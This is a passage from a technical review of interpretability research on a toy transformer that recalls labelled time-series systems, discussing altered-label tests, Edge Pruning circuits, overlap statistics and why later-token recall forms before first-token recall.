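The difference is probably in what training rewards. The transformers in those two studies had to predict under uncertainty throughout training, so averaging helped. In the labelled time-series task, the first state after a repeated label always identifies the old system, so the model almost never has to choose between tied candidates at the second state. Training therefore doesn't reward it for learning to break the tie with the label.

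Lack of practice with ties doesn't fully explain the model's errors, because they continue after the tie ends. Only one old matrix takes $\mathbf{x}_{10}$ to $\mathbf{x}_{11}$, so $\mathbf{x}_{11}$ settles which matrix applies. In the example, a move from (0, 1) to (−1, 0) rules out B. An ideal observation-based predictor would then get the third state exactly right, but the trained model predicts it much worse than on normal traces. The model also does worse on the seventh and eighth states, even though the resumed segment by then contains enough states to determine its matrix without recall. Daniels and colleagues therefore describe the later-token mechanism as a suboptimal version of observation-based recall.

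The errors might persist because the model uses a shortcut. All the states in a sequence have the same norm, but the norm normally differs between sequences. On a normal trace, a model could find the old segment by looking for states with the same norm as the one it has just read, without checking any matrix. When every system passes through the same $\mathbf{x}_{10}$, the states in all the segments have the same norm, so the shortcut fails however many more states the model reads. The shortcut would also fit the growth of the later errors in larger haystacks, where more segments have similar norms. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by giving all the old systems states of equal norm and *different* next states. If the model got worse on the later states of those traces, it would be relying on the norm.

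The first-token error in this test drops at the same late stage as on normal traces. Daniels and colleagues count this as evidence for label-based recall, but it's weak evidence because, as they point out in a footnote, the first state is a valid continuation of every system in the haystack. The model therefore gets it right whichever system it recalls.

The curve is more informative about the period before recall emerges, when the error stays high. A model that responded to the repeated label by averaging the continuations of the old systems would have low error on these traces, because the average of identical states is the correct answer. The early model therefore isn't averaging. It can continue an old sequence from a state, but a repeated label doesn't yet make it continue any old sequence.

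### A label that has not appeared before

In another test, Daniels and colleagues replaced the final open label with one that the trace hadn't used, and the states after it again continued the needle. The researchers expected the model to output zeros for the first state, as it should for a new system, and then to ignore the label and continue the needle accurately.

As predicted, the first-token error stays near 1 throughout training. The errors on the second and third states also match those on normal traces, but only for about the first 30 million training examples. They then rise abruptly, as the model starts to treat the continuation of an old sequence, at least partly, as the beginning of a new one.

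In the example, suppose an unfamiliar label comes first, followed by (0, 1). The model at 20 million examples would recognise (0, 1) as A's next state and predict (−1, 0). If it instead restarts completely, it treats (0, 1) as the first state of a new system, so it outputs zeros and its squared error is 1.

The higher error need not mean that the model has lost an ability, because restarting is correct under the rules of training, where an open label that is new to the trace always introduces a new system. A new system could in principle start at any state, including the one where an old system would have resumed, so the states don't contradict the label. A predictor that fully understood the labels would restart here, and the test would count this as an error. The error rises shortly after first-token recall emerges, and Daniels and colleagues suggest that the model has by then learned that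 unseen labels call for a restart.

This is the clearest evidence that the label affects the later tokens, and the result depends heavily on the checkpoint. A researcher who tested the model at 25 million examples would have concluded that unseen labels have no effect on later predictions. The final checkpoint, at 62.5 million examples, comes well after the change.

So the abstract of *Emergence, pretraining loss and associative recall*, a companion paper on the same toy task, goes too far if one applies it to the late model. It describes some of the model's abilities as seeming to "completely ignore" context that a human would find very salient. *Different simultaneous mechanisms for in-context recall have distinct learning dynamics* is nearer the mark with "largely agnostic to the discrete labels". (In the language model OLMo-2, an unseen label left the second token's accuracy unaffected.)

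### An old label before a new system

The remaining test reverses the mismatch. The haystack has two systems. The final open label belongs to the first, but the states after it come from a third system that hasn't appeared before.

Suppose A's label is followed by (0.6, −0.8), a state that neither A nor B would produce from (1, 0). Label-based recall still rotates this state by 90° and predicts (0.8, 0.6). Observation-based recall treats it as the first state of a new system, because it fits no old one, and outputs zeros because it has only that one state to predict from.

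The model starts again, and from the second state on, its errors match those for a new system with its own new label. Only the first-token error differs, because there the model uses the label to continue the old sequence. Daniels and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can restart without a new label.

So an old label doesn't stop the model from restarting, but late in training a new label can make it restart when it otherwise wouldn't. Both results would fit a rule that the model restarts if the label is new or if the states fit no old system. Under this rule, the label affects later predictions only by marking a system as new. It doesn't help choose which old system to continue, which agrees with the failure to break ties. The rule is too simple to be exactly right, since the restart after an unseen label may be only partial. Daniels and colleagues conclude more cautiously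 that the restart mechanism may be neither purely label-based nor purely observation-based.

### Could one mechanism combine both cues?

Label-based recall alone can't explain why the later predictions survive a swapped label, and observation-based recall alone can't explain how the model gets the first token right or why, after 30 million examples, an unseen label disrupts the later predictions. Daniels and colleagues conclude that the model uses more than one mechanism, relying on the label for the first prediction and on the states for most of the later ones.

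Of the four tests, only the one in which every system shares the same next state gives strong evidence against a single-mechanism explanation. In that explanation, the model adds up all the evidence about which system is active and gives a state more weight than a label. It would rely on the label for the first token, when it has nothing else, and override a swapped label as soon as a state contradicted it. When every system shares the same next state, that state doesn't favor any of them, so even a weak contribution from the label should be enough to identify the right one. The model should therefore do well on this test, but its second-state error is near 1.0.

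A narrower version is still possible, in which one set of induction-like heads matches whatever item the model has just read, first the label and then a state. Such a model would depend on the label for the first token and ignore a swapped label afterwards. It would also fail to use the label to break a tie between later tokens, because by then it would be matching a state. The effect of unseen labels on later tokens would need a separate explanation, since the label is then at least one position back. The other results fit this version, so the four tests don't show that the two predictions use different components.

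## The pruned circuits for the first and second predictions

The altered traces don't show whether the same heads make both predictions. If they do, the connections into and out of those heads should appear in both the circuit for the first prediction and the circuit for the second. Daniels and colleagues searched for the two circuits and found that they share no connections, calling them "completely distinct". This lack of overlap is their only direct evidence that the model uses different components for the two predictions.

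### How Edge Pruning finds a circuit

Every head and MLP reads what earlier components have added to the residual stream, so you can draw a transformer as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one. A head has three sets of incoming edges, because its queries, keys and values can each draw on different earlier components. Even GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often use for circuit studies, has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

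Nobody can test every subset of that many edges. One older method removes edges one at a time, and another ranks them by a quick estimate of their importance. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turned the search into a training problem instead. Their method works like this:

1. Freeze the model's weights, and give the edge from each component *j* to each later component *i* a mask $z_{ji}$ that can take any value from 0 to 1.
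2. Pair every prompt with a slightly different, "corrupted" prompt that has a different answer. If a prompt mentions Juana and Kristi, ends with "Kristi gave it to" and calls for "Juana", the corrupted prompt might have another name in Juana's place.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output. Then run it on the original prompt, but give each component a blend of original and stored signals, in proportions set by the masks.
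4. Adjust the masks by gradient descent, so that the model's output changes as little as possible while more and more edges lose their original signal.
5. Choose a threshold and round every mask to 0 or 1. The edges with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

In symbols, component *i* receives

$$\sum_{j<i}\left(z_{ji}\,\mathbf{y}_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_j\right)$$

where $\mathbf{y}_j$ is the output of component *j* in the current run and $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_j$ is its stored output from the corrupted prompt. An edge with a mask of 1 works normally. An edge with a mask of 0 delivers only the corrupted signal, so it can't help the model to tell the two prompts apart.

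The loss in step 4 has one term for accuracy and another for sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

The first term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's. In the other terms, *s* is the share of edges removed so far and *t* is a target that rises during training. The method also adjusts the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to keep *s* close to *t*. A second set of masks switches off whole components, which removes many edges at once. Without these masks, Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching high sparsity.

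Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered both circuits exactly. They also compared it with two older methods on the task with Juana and Kristi in GPT-2 small, using circuits with 96.6% of the edges removed. With 200 examples, the Edge Pruning circuit matched the full model more closely, with a KL divergence of 0.25 compared with 0.92 and 3.47 for the older methods.

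### The two circuits in the toy model

The toy model outputs five numbers, not probabilities, so Daniels and colleagues replaced the KL term with squared error, scaled up by a constant *k*:

$$\mathcal{L}' = k\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{squared error}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}}$ stands for the sparsity terms. They looked for one circuit that predicts the first state after the repeated label and another that predicts the second, using traces with five systems in the haystack. They don't mention corrupted traces and set the pruned edges to 0, so a removed edge presumably delivers nothing at all. They measured the errors after rounding, which ensures that no removed edge still contributes through a small leftover mask value. The errors are means:

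| | Edges | Error on the first prediction | Error on the second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for the first prediction | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Circuit for the second prediction | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The larger circuit has about 0.6% of the model's edges and the smaller one about 0.12%. Each performs almost as well as the full model on the prediction it was pruned for, but far worse on the other.

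The edge counts are a little puzzling. Daniels and colleagues give a target sparsity of 98%, which would leave about 659 edges. The masks for whole components may explain the difference, because in the original method they can remove more edges after the edge masks have reached the target. The total of 32,936 edges is also puzzling. By this way of counting, it is exactly the total for a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, but the main toy model has 8 heads per layer and would have 15,656. The pruned model came from an earlier training run, so it may have had more heads.

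The search doesn't require the surviving edges to form a complete path from input to output. Each circuit must contain at least one such path, because otherwise its output would be the same for every trace and it couldn't beat the zero predictor. But some of the 200 edges may never reach the output, or may start at a component that receives no input and can only output a constant. Hanna and colleagues delete such edges before they evaluate a circuit. For a task on subject–verb agreement, one method produced circuits of 100 and 200 edges that had no edges left after this step. So the number of edges that carry information from input to output in the toy circuits could be well below 200 and 40.

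### Whether zero shared edges is surprising

Suppose you picked 200 edges at random from 32,936, and then another 40. The expected number in both sets would be

$$\frac{200 \times 40}{32{,}936} \approx 0.24$$

and there would be no shared edge about 78% of the time. (With 15,656 edges in total, the expected number is 0.51 and the chance of no shared edge is about 60%.) Two circuits this small will usually be disjoint unless something forces them to overlap. Zero is therefore informative only if a single mechanism *would* have forced the search to keep the same edges twice.

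A simple control is to prune the model twice for the *same* prediction, with different random seeds, and count the edges that both circuits contain. Zero overlap between the first and second predictions would be striking if two circuits for the second prediction shared 30 of their 40 edges, but it would mean very little if they shared only one or two. Daniels and colleagues don't report this control, so I don't think the zero overlap is strong evidence that the two predictions use different mechanisms.

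Bhaskar and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds for each of three tasks, which gives 66 pairs of circuits per task. They measured each pair's *intersection over union*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The values were generally between 0.5 and 0.7, so two circuits of equal size would share about 67% to 82% of their edges. If the toy model behaved the same way, two circuits for the second prediction would share roughly 27 to 33 of their 40 edges.

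That suggests the zero overlap is meaningful, but the comparison is imperfect. The GPT-2 circuits kept between 1% and 3% of the edges, many times the share in the 40-edge circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues also replaced removed signals with corrupted ones instead of setting them to zero. Either difference could change how consistently the search picks the same edges. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library with thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms and matched baselines, should make it easier to run such controls and to check whether another algorithm also finds disjoint circuits.

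The two proposed mechanisms also don't require completely separate circuits. In both label-based and observation-based recall, once the model has identified the old system, it has to apply that system's matrix to a state and send the result to the output. You might expect the circuits to share at least some edges for this last step. They may share none because the relevant state is in a different place for each prediction. The model has to fetch $\mathbf{x}_9$ from the haystack for the first prediction, but it has just read $\mathbf{x}_{10}$ when it makes the second. Alternatively, the model may have several routes for the same computation, and each search may have kept a different one.

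### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Spare routes are a general problem for circuit discovery. In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data and the modelling assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that mechanistic explanations of neural networks aren't identifiable in this sense. Different circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour with zero error, and there can be more than one valid interpretation of what a single circuit computes.

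A search that rewards sparsity makes this worse. If the toy model has two copies of a useful computation, the search is likely to discard one, because keeping both adds edges and barely reduces the error. Which copy it keeps might depend on the random seed or on small differences between the two prediction tasks.

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components may be vital and others redundant, since the overlap between same-task circuits was high but far from complete. They also found edges whose removal did not affect the full model but somewhat changed the circuit's output. One explanation they give is that the search had dropped backup components that would otherwise have compensated for the removal.

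Hanna and colleagues distinguish between a *faithful* circuit, which reproduces the model's behaviour on a task, and a *complete* one, which contains every component that matters, including those that worsen performance. Many circuits can be equally faithful, but Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique. The claim that the model uses separate components is a claim about complete circuits. Daniels and colleagues found small circuits with low error but didn't test whether those circuits are complete.

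If Daniels and colleagues had found shared edges, that wouldn't have refuted the idea of two mechanisms either, because different strategies can use some of the same circuitry. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied a transformer in which in-context learning shares sub-circuits with a competing strategy that relies partly on information stored in the weights.

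### What each circuit can do on the other prediction

We can also compare two circuits by running each on the other's task instead of counting shared edges. Hanna and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2 small. For each of nine simple tasks, such as naming the country for a capital or completing a year, they found a circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They then measured the overlap between every pair of circuits and tested each circuit on the other tasks.

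Most pairs had an edge overlap (again intersection over union) of only 0.05 to 0.15, compared with about 0.4 for closely related tasks. Overlap and performance on the other task were strongly correlated, at 0.83 for edges and 0.86 for components. But the correlation came largely from the extremes. Where the overlap was moderate, it was a poor guide to what a circuit could do:

- The circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a component overlap of 0.58. The first scored 0.61 on the second's task, where 1 means full performance. In the reverse direction, the score was 0.2.
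- Two circuits for picking a larger number, one in price ranges and one in number sequences, had a similar component overlap of 0.64. Both did well on the other's task.

Hanna and colleagues attribute the mismatch to some edges mattering much more than others. For instance, the edge from the input to the first MLP is often crucial. They recommend testing circuits across tasks instead of relying on overlap, though they accept that *zero* overlap predicts poor performance on the other task.

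The toy circuits don't clearly fit that pattern. On a scale where the zero predictor's error of 1 scores 0 and the full model's error scores 1, the circuit for the second prediction scores about 0.68 on the first prediction, and the circuit for the first scores about 0.36 on the second. These are moderate scores for circuits that share no edges. Averaging the continuations of the five old segments would give an error of 0.8 on the first prediction, while the second prediction's 40-edge circuit has an error of 0.32. On this reading, much of the information needed for the first prediction can reach the output without the first circuit's 200 edges.

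However, this depends on how Daniels and colleagues calculated the errors in the table, which they don't state. Elsewhere they add up the squared errors of the five coordinates, and the zero predictor's expected error is 1. If they averaged over the coordinates here, as machine-learning software often does by default, the zero predictor's error would be 0.2. Then 0.32 and 0.64 would both be worse than predicting zero, so neither circuit would be of any use for the other's task, and the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger. The full model's error on the first prediction is 0.002 in the table but about 0.015 for the main model, which hints at averaging, although these are different models and the second figure is a median.

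By contrast, Bhaskar and colleagues used the same method to argue that two mechanisms are largely shared. They asked the language model CodeLlama-13B to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True", using either a prompt with an instruction or one with three worked examples. The circuit for instructions had 1,041 edges and the circuit for examples had 1,464, out of nearly 3.9 million. The two circuits shared 653 edges, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 0.4 on average.

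Bhaskar and colleagues also tested each circuit on the other's prompts. The circuit for instructions got 74.5% of the answers right on prompts with examples, and the circuit for examples got 75.75% right on prompts with an instruction, compared with 89.25% and 82% for the full model. The 653 shared edges, run as their own circuit, got 72.5% right with instructions and 68.25% with examples. Guessing would get about half right. All three tests suggest that the two circuits share some of their mechanism, but Bhaskar and colleagues note that the shared edges don't account for the whole performance, and they used a single random seed.

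Daniels and colleagues could also remove each toy circuit from the full model. Their table shows that a few edges are enough for a prediction under the conditions they tested, but not that those edges are necessary in the full model. If removing the 200 edges ruined the first prediction but not the second, and removing the 40 did the reverse, that would be strong evidence for separate components. If neither removal did much harm, the model would have to have other ways of making the predictions.

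### One haystack and an earlier model

Daniels and colleagues pruned the model on only one haystack configuration. The traces had different initial states but all contained the same five matrices in the same order. In a footnote, they call for testing more configurations and using separate data to find and evaluate the circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues used separate data for these two steps to avoid results caused by overfitting.

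Overfitting is a serious worry because a fixed configuration allows shortcuts. In the main tests, the resumed segment is always the first one in the haystack. If it was also first in the pruning data, a circuit could make the first prediction by always continuing the first segment, without using the label. So neither the 200-edge circuit's low error nor the 40-edge circuit's error of 0.32 establishes that the circuit uses the label for recall.

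The second prediction allows an even simpler shortcut. Because the same system resumes every time, the correct answer is always the same rotation of the state the model has just read. An orthogonal 5 × 5 matrix has only ten free parameters, while there are about 2⁴⁴⁰ ways to choose 40 edges out of 32,936. The search could have found a set of edges that roughly imitates this one rotation and ignores the haystack. This is speculation, and gradient descent on the masks may be unlikely to find such a set. Daniels and colleagues could easily check by running both circuits on the other 49 of the 50 haystack configurations they built for their other tests. They could also give the circuits the altered traces. A circuit that performs label-based recall should follow a swapped label to the wrong system, as the full model does.

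Work on language models gives another reason to vary the haystack. *Mixing Mechanisms* studies how models retrieve paired items, such as who loves pie after reading "Ann loves pie". Earlier research on short lists found that models look up the answer by its position in the context. With longer lists, this lookup becomes unreliable for items in the middle, and models supplement it with other mechanisms. A circuit for the first of five systems might likewise be incomplete for the tenth of nineteen.

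The pruned model also differs from the one in the other experiments. It came from an earlier training run, in which Daniels and colleagues sampled the orthogonal matrices from a non-uniform distribution. The late emergence of first-token recall and the results with altered labels come from the main model. Nobody has shown that a single model has both the disjoint circuits and the different responses to labels, though it's reasonable to expect the two models to work in similar ways, since the architecture and the task are nearly the same.

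Daniels and colleagues looked for circuits for only the first and second predictions. A circuit for the third would also be useful. In their account, the second and third predictions rely on the same observation-based mechanism, so their circuits should overlap heavily. If those circuits were disjoint too, the separation between the first and second would no longer suggest different mechanisms. Two circuits also can't settle whether there are "at least two" mechanisms, as in the abstract of *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, or just "two", as in the abstract of *Different simultaneous mechanisms for in-context recall have distinct learning dynamics*.

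### Circuits that depend on token position

Edge Pruning keeps or removes an edge at every position in the context, including the haystack, the repeated label and every state after it. In the toy task, a head that matched the label for the first prediction and the state for the second would use the same edges both times, so a reliable search would include those edges in both circuits. Their absence from one circuit is therefore evidence against a single set of induction-like heads making both predictions, a possibility the altered traces couldn't exclude. The strength of this evidence depends on the missing control.

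The disadvantage is that the circuits don't show at which positions each edge matters. Both predictions depend on computations in the haystack, where the model might combine each state with its successor, and on computations at the latest position. A position-independent circuit doesn't distinguish between these. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) points out that existing methods treat components as equally relevant at every position, and so can miss mechanisms that vary between positions.

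They extend edge attribution patching, a gradient-based method that ranks edges by estimated importance, to score each edge separately at each position. Prompts vary in length, so the tenth token of one may not play the same role as the tenth token of another. They address this with a *dataset schema*, which divides each prompt into spans with similar meanings, such as the subject of a sentence, so that the search can compare spans instead of position numbers. The resulting circuits have a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than those from earlier methods.

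The toy traces would suit this approach because every test trace has the same layout. Researchers could separate the edges used in the haystack from those used at the repeated label or at $\mathbf{x}_{10}$. They might find that both predictions use the same early processing and differ only at the end. But if they count the same head as a different component at each position, a circuit that ends at the label and one that ends at the next state will look different at the last step even when they use the same heads.

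How far a circuit generalises also depends on the position of the predicted token. Studies of circuits in language models usually measure a single output token. In the task about years, for example, GPT-2 reads "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" and has to supply two more digits. The century is already in the prompt, so the circuit explains how the model completes a year but may not explain how it would begin one. In the task about capitals, the metric compares the correct country with an incorrect one, so it does not test how the model would continue a name that takes several tokens.

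A researcher who wants to extend such a circuit to a whole answer can put the correct beginning in the prompt and test the circuit on the next token. This takes little more work than running the circuit again. In the toy model, the error of the circuit for the first prediction rises from 0.01 to 0.64 when it has to predict one token further. That is a large drop in accuracy however Daniels and colleagues calculated the errors, and whether or not the full model uses the same components for both tokens. But the result comes from only one configuration of one small model, so we can't use it to estimate how often circuits in language models fail in this way.

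## Why the later-token mechanism may form first

The toy model learns observation-based recall first, even though it can't predict the first token after a repeated label and label-based recall would work for every token after that label. Daniels and colleagues propose an explanation but don't test it. Training minimises the average error over tokens, so gradient descent strengthens any rule that is roughly right on most of them, even one that can't do the whole task. Once that rule works, less error remains, so the gradient towards a better rule is weaker. The better rule therefore forms later, where the approximate one fails, such as at the start of a segment. Even then, the model may not use the better rule on tokens that the first one already handles.

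### What the first rule leaves to learn

With squared error, the argument takes one line. Suppose the model's output is a sum, $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ comes from observation-based recall and $\mathbf{b}$ from label-based recall, and let $\mathbf{y}$ be the correct state. The gradient that trains the label-based part is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mathbf{b}}\lVert\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2 = 2(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{y})$$

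On a later token, $\mathbf{a}$ may already be close to $\mathbf{y}$. If $\mathbf{b}$ is still zero, the gradient is then nearly zero, and the label-based part learns almost nothing from that token. On the first token, observation-based recall cannot help with the prediction, so $\mathbf{a}$ is zero and the gradient is as large as it would be without that mechanism.

So competition explains well why the model still doesn't use the label at later tokens, even where only the label could break a tie. It explains less well why first-token recall comes so late. Competition would cause that delay only if label-based recall depended on what it would otherwise have learned from the later tokens.

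On the first six states of a resumed segment from a system that the context already determines, a model that treats the segment as new has expected squared errors of 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, or 4 in total. Perfect label-based recall would remove all of this error, while perfect observation-based recall would remove all but the error of 1 on the first state. So once a model has perfect observation-based recall, the most it can gain by also reading the label falls from 4 to 1. This could considerably delay learning to use the label, but training would still favor learning it.

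### How rare first tokens are

First tokens of resumed segments also make up a small share of what the model has to predict. The figures below are calculations from the task's design, not measurements, and they ignore the rare cases where cuts coincide or fall next to each other:

| Systems allowed in the trace | Share of traces | Average segments | Average resumed segments | First tokens of resumed segments, as a share of scored predictions |
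|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 3 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 16% | 5 | 3.1 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 4% | 11 | 6.5 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 21 | 12.2 | 5.9% |

With five systems, for example, a trace has on average ten cuts, and therefore 11 segments. Their 22 labels and the start symbol leave 228 states to predict. About 4.5 segments introduce a system and the rest resume one, so about 6.5 of the 228 predictions are for the first token after a system resumes. Over all traces, the share is about 2.3%.

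In the 45% of traces that allow only one system, the model doesn't have to choose between systems, so it doesn't need to learn what the labels stand for.

A resumed segment normally has exactly one first token and one second token, so rarity alone can't explain why the model learns to predict the second before the first. But the two mechanisms differ in how many tokens can train them. Observation-based recall improves the second to sixth predictions of a resumed segment, so training on any of these may help with the others. Label-based recall improves one prediction per resumed segment if the model uses it only at the start.

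### Pretraining loss and model size

Daniels and colleagues also compared their four model sizes by *pretraining loss*, the average squared error on traces like those in training but built from new systems. They based the comparison on earlier work with language models, which found that many abilities appear when pretraining loss falls below a threshold, whatever the model's size.

The toy models broadly fit this pattern. In one comparison, models of all four sizes learn first-token recall at a loss of about 0.065, although the larger ones need fewer examples. Second-token recall begins to appear at a loss slightly above 0.1. In another comparison, the smallest model's first-token recall appears at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others'.

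This suggests that size matters mainly because larger models reduce their loss sooner. It doesn't explain why the second-token ability appears first. Loss falls through most of training, so whichever ability appears later will usually appear at a lower loss, and the two thresholds add little to what the training curves already show about the order.

The first tokens also contribute little to the loss. By the same calculation as before, outputting zeros for the first token of every resumed segment adds only about 0.02 to a model's average error, so most of the fall from 0.1 to 0.065 must come from better predictions elsewhere. You would expect this if training first improves the predictions that reduce the loss most, but also if first-token recall is harder to learn.

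### Competition between circuits on Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues tested competition between mechanisms by intervening in training. Their two-layer transformers learn from sequences produced by a fixed set of *K* Markov chains, each with ten possible symbols. Besides memorising the chains and recognising which one produced a sequence, a model can generalise, which means estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself. Either strategy can use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs, which gives four *phases*:

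| Phase | Strategy | Evidence from the context | Subcircuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Generalise | Single symbols | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the first MLP converts the average into a prediction |
| G₂ | Generalise | Pairs | An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what followed them |
| M₁ | Memorise | Single symbols | The two MLPs combine the average with the current symbol to retrieve a stored chain |
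| M₂ | Memorise | Pairs | The first layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the encodings, and the second MLP uses the average to retrieve a stored chain |

These subcircuits were traced by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average over a batch and measuring how much the prediction changed.

All the models start in G₁. What happens next depends on *K*:

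- With fewer than about 94 chains, the model moves to M₁ and then gradually to M₂. It never learns to generalise from pairs.
- With more than about 94, it jumps to G₂. If *K* is below a second threshold, it eventually memorises the chains anyway and drifts into M₂.
- Above the second threshold, which Gibson and colleagues estimate at about 7,000, it should stay in G₂ however long it trains.

They attribute the first threshold to a race between subcircuits. Suppose the model mixes the predictions of two subcircuits, *a* and *b*:

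$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

If *a* currently gives the correct symbol a higher probability than *b* does, training increases $\vartheta$. The gradient that reaches *b* is multiplied by $1-\vartheta$, so *b* then learns more slowly. If $\vartheta$ changes faster than the subcircuits do, a small early lead can decide the outcome, even if *b* would eventually have predicted better. The results near the threshold were consistent with this. Of 64 models trained on 94 chains, with only the random seed varying, each either developed an induction head early or didn't develop one within 50,000 steps.

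Two interventions support this account. In one, Gibson and colleagues slowed the growth of the first layer's attention to the previous symbol, which the induction head depends on, without changing how the model computes its predictions. This roughly doubled the threshold, so memorisation prevailed with up to about twice as many chains. In the other, they sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain, which raised the threshold tenfold.

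The second threshold seems to come from limited capacity instead. In a simplified model of the memorising subcircuit, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP made memorisation stop being useful at a tenth as many chains.

An early mechanism can therefore hinder the formation of a competing one, as Daniels and colleagues propose. But the two competing subcircuits here can both make a prediction at every position, whereas in the labelled time-series task, observation-based recall can't predict the first token and so can't outcompete another mechanism there. A model's phase also depends on training time and the number of chains, not on position in an answer, so a model in G₂ doesn't use one subcircuit for the first symbol after a cue and another for the next.

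Gibson and colleagues also give reason to doubt that the delay requires a competing mechanism. The model can't memorise an unlimited number of chains, yet it still spends a long time in G₁ before it jumps to G₂. They explain the wait with two quantities, the strength $\delta$ of the first layer's attention to the previous symbol and the strength $\beta$ of the second layer's matching. To a first approximation, the loss depends on the product $\beta\delta$, so increasing either one doesn't reduce the loss while the other is zero. Small statistical biases in the data slowly increase both until the loss drops suddenly.

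Label-based recall also has parts that are little use on their own, such as finding the old segment and applying its matrix. The first-token error could stay flat for a long time because these parts take time to form together, even without competition.

### Strategies that also help each other

An early mechanism can also help a later one to form. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of competition and cooperation *coopetition*. In their transformer, in-context learning appears quickly but is later replaced by a strategy that relies partly on stored information. Their minimal mathematical model of this exchange led them to test what happens when the examples in the context match the item in the query. The long-run bias towards the stored strategy disappeared, and in-context learning persisted.

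Daniels and colleagues see their toy model as different from the transformer studied by Singh and colleagues. In that transformer, the early strategy brings out information that the later one can use, but they see no such help between observation-based and label-based recall in the toy model. Still, the experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests another reason why the toy model keeps using observation-based recall for later tokens. An early strategy may survive if the late one has little long-run advantage, and observation-based recall is already accurate on ordinary traces with few systems. However, the two strategies in the Singh study replace each other over the course of training rather than dividing up the tokens of one answer.

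A regularity in the data can also cause a model to learn in an unexpected order. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a transformer with about 2 million parameters on a puzzle in which potions transform stones. Each puzzle has eight stones at the corners of a cube, and each potion moves a stone along one edge. They hid all examples of one pair of potions, which split the cube into two halves, and asked the model for the effect of one of them. The model had to choose the opposite half and then the right stone in it.

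The model began learning to pick the right stone within a half before it learned to choose the right half, though you would expect the reverse. Its accuracy on the stone, counted only when it had chosen the right half, rose between about epochs 100 and 240, while its choice of half stayed at or below chance until around epoch 220. Each stone had a number attached, its "reward", which showed the model which stones were neighbours. Two of a stone's three neighbours are in its own half, so learning to pick neighbours at first made the model choose the wrong half more often. When Saha and colleagues hid all the reward values from the trained model, its accuracy fell below 10%.

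The score for the stone resembles the second-token score in the toy task, since both measure a later choice given that the earlier one is correct. This is a reason to look for a specific cue behind the toy model's early success, such as the norm of the states, before attributing that success to a general law of gradient descent.

### Rules with and without a tag

If labels were generally harder to learn than observations, a model should do worse when it has to read a rule from a label than when it has to infer the rule. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, found the opposite. Their transformers predict sequences of whole numbers from 0 to 126, in which the previous two numbers determine the next:

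$$q_t = a_1q_{t-1} + a_2q_{t-2} \pmod{127}$$

Each choice of $a_1$ and $a_2$ defines a rule. In one version of the task, a tag before each number identifies the rule that produces it, and the rule can change at every step. In the other version, the model has to infer a single rule from the numbers without tags. A two-layer transformer learned a mixture of ten rules with tags but only two without them. A four-layer transformer learned 20 rules with tags.

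The result of Chen and colleagues is compatible with the toy model, which learns to infer the system from a state before it learns to use the label, because the tags differ from the toy task's labels in two ways. A tag keeps its meaning throughout training, so the model can store that meaning in its weights, whereas the toy task's labels have a new meaning in every context. The tag also appears immediately before every number, while the toy model gets only one label per segment. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that labels are hard to use in general, but they may still be hard to use when their meaning is new in every context.

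Another of their experiments comes closer to the gradient explanation. Some rules that use three previous numbers have an equivalent shortcut that uses only two. For instance, any sequence that follows

$$q_t = q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} + q_{t-3}$$

also follows

$$q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$$

The shortcut uses fewer numbers but needs one from a step further back, so it can't make the first prediction, $q_4$, and works only from $q_5$ onwards. As in the toy task, the model can learn either a rule that works at every position or an easier one that works only after the first.

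When the shortcut became available soon after the start, the models readily learned it and struggled with the original rule. When it became available somewhat later, they learned the shortcut first and then the original rule. When it became available much later, they learned the original rule directly.

Chen and colleagues then multiplied the loss on the first prediction by 40. The shortcut phase disappeared, and the models' accuracy at every position was consistent with the original rule. The later predictions, where the shortcut would have been easier, took longer to learn.

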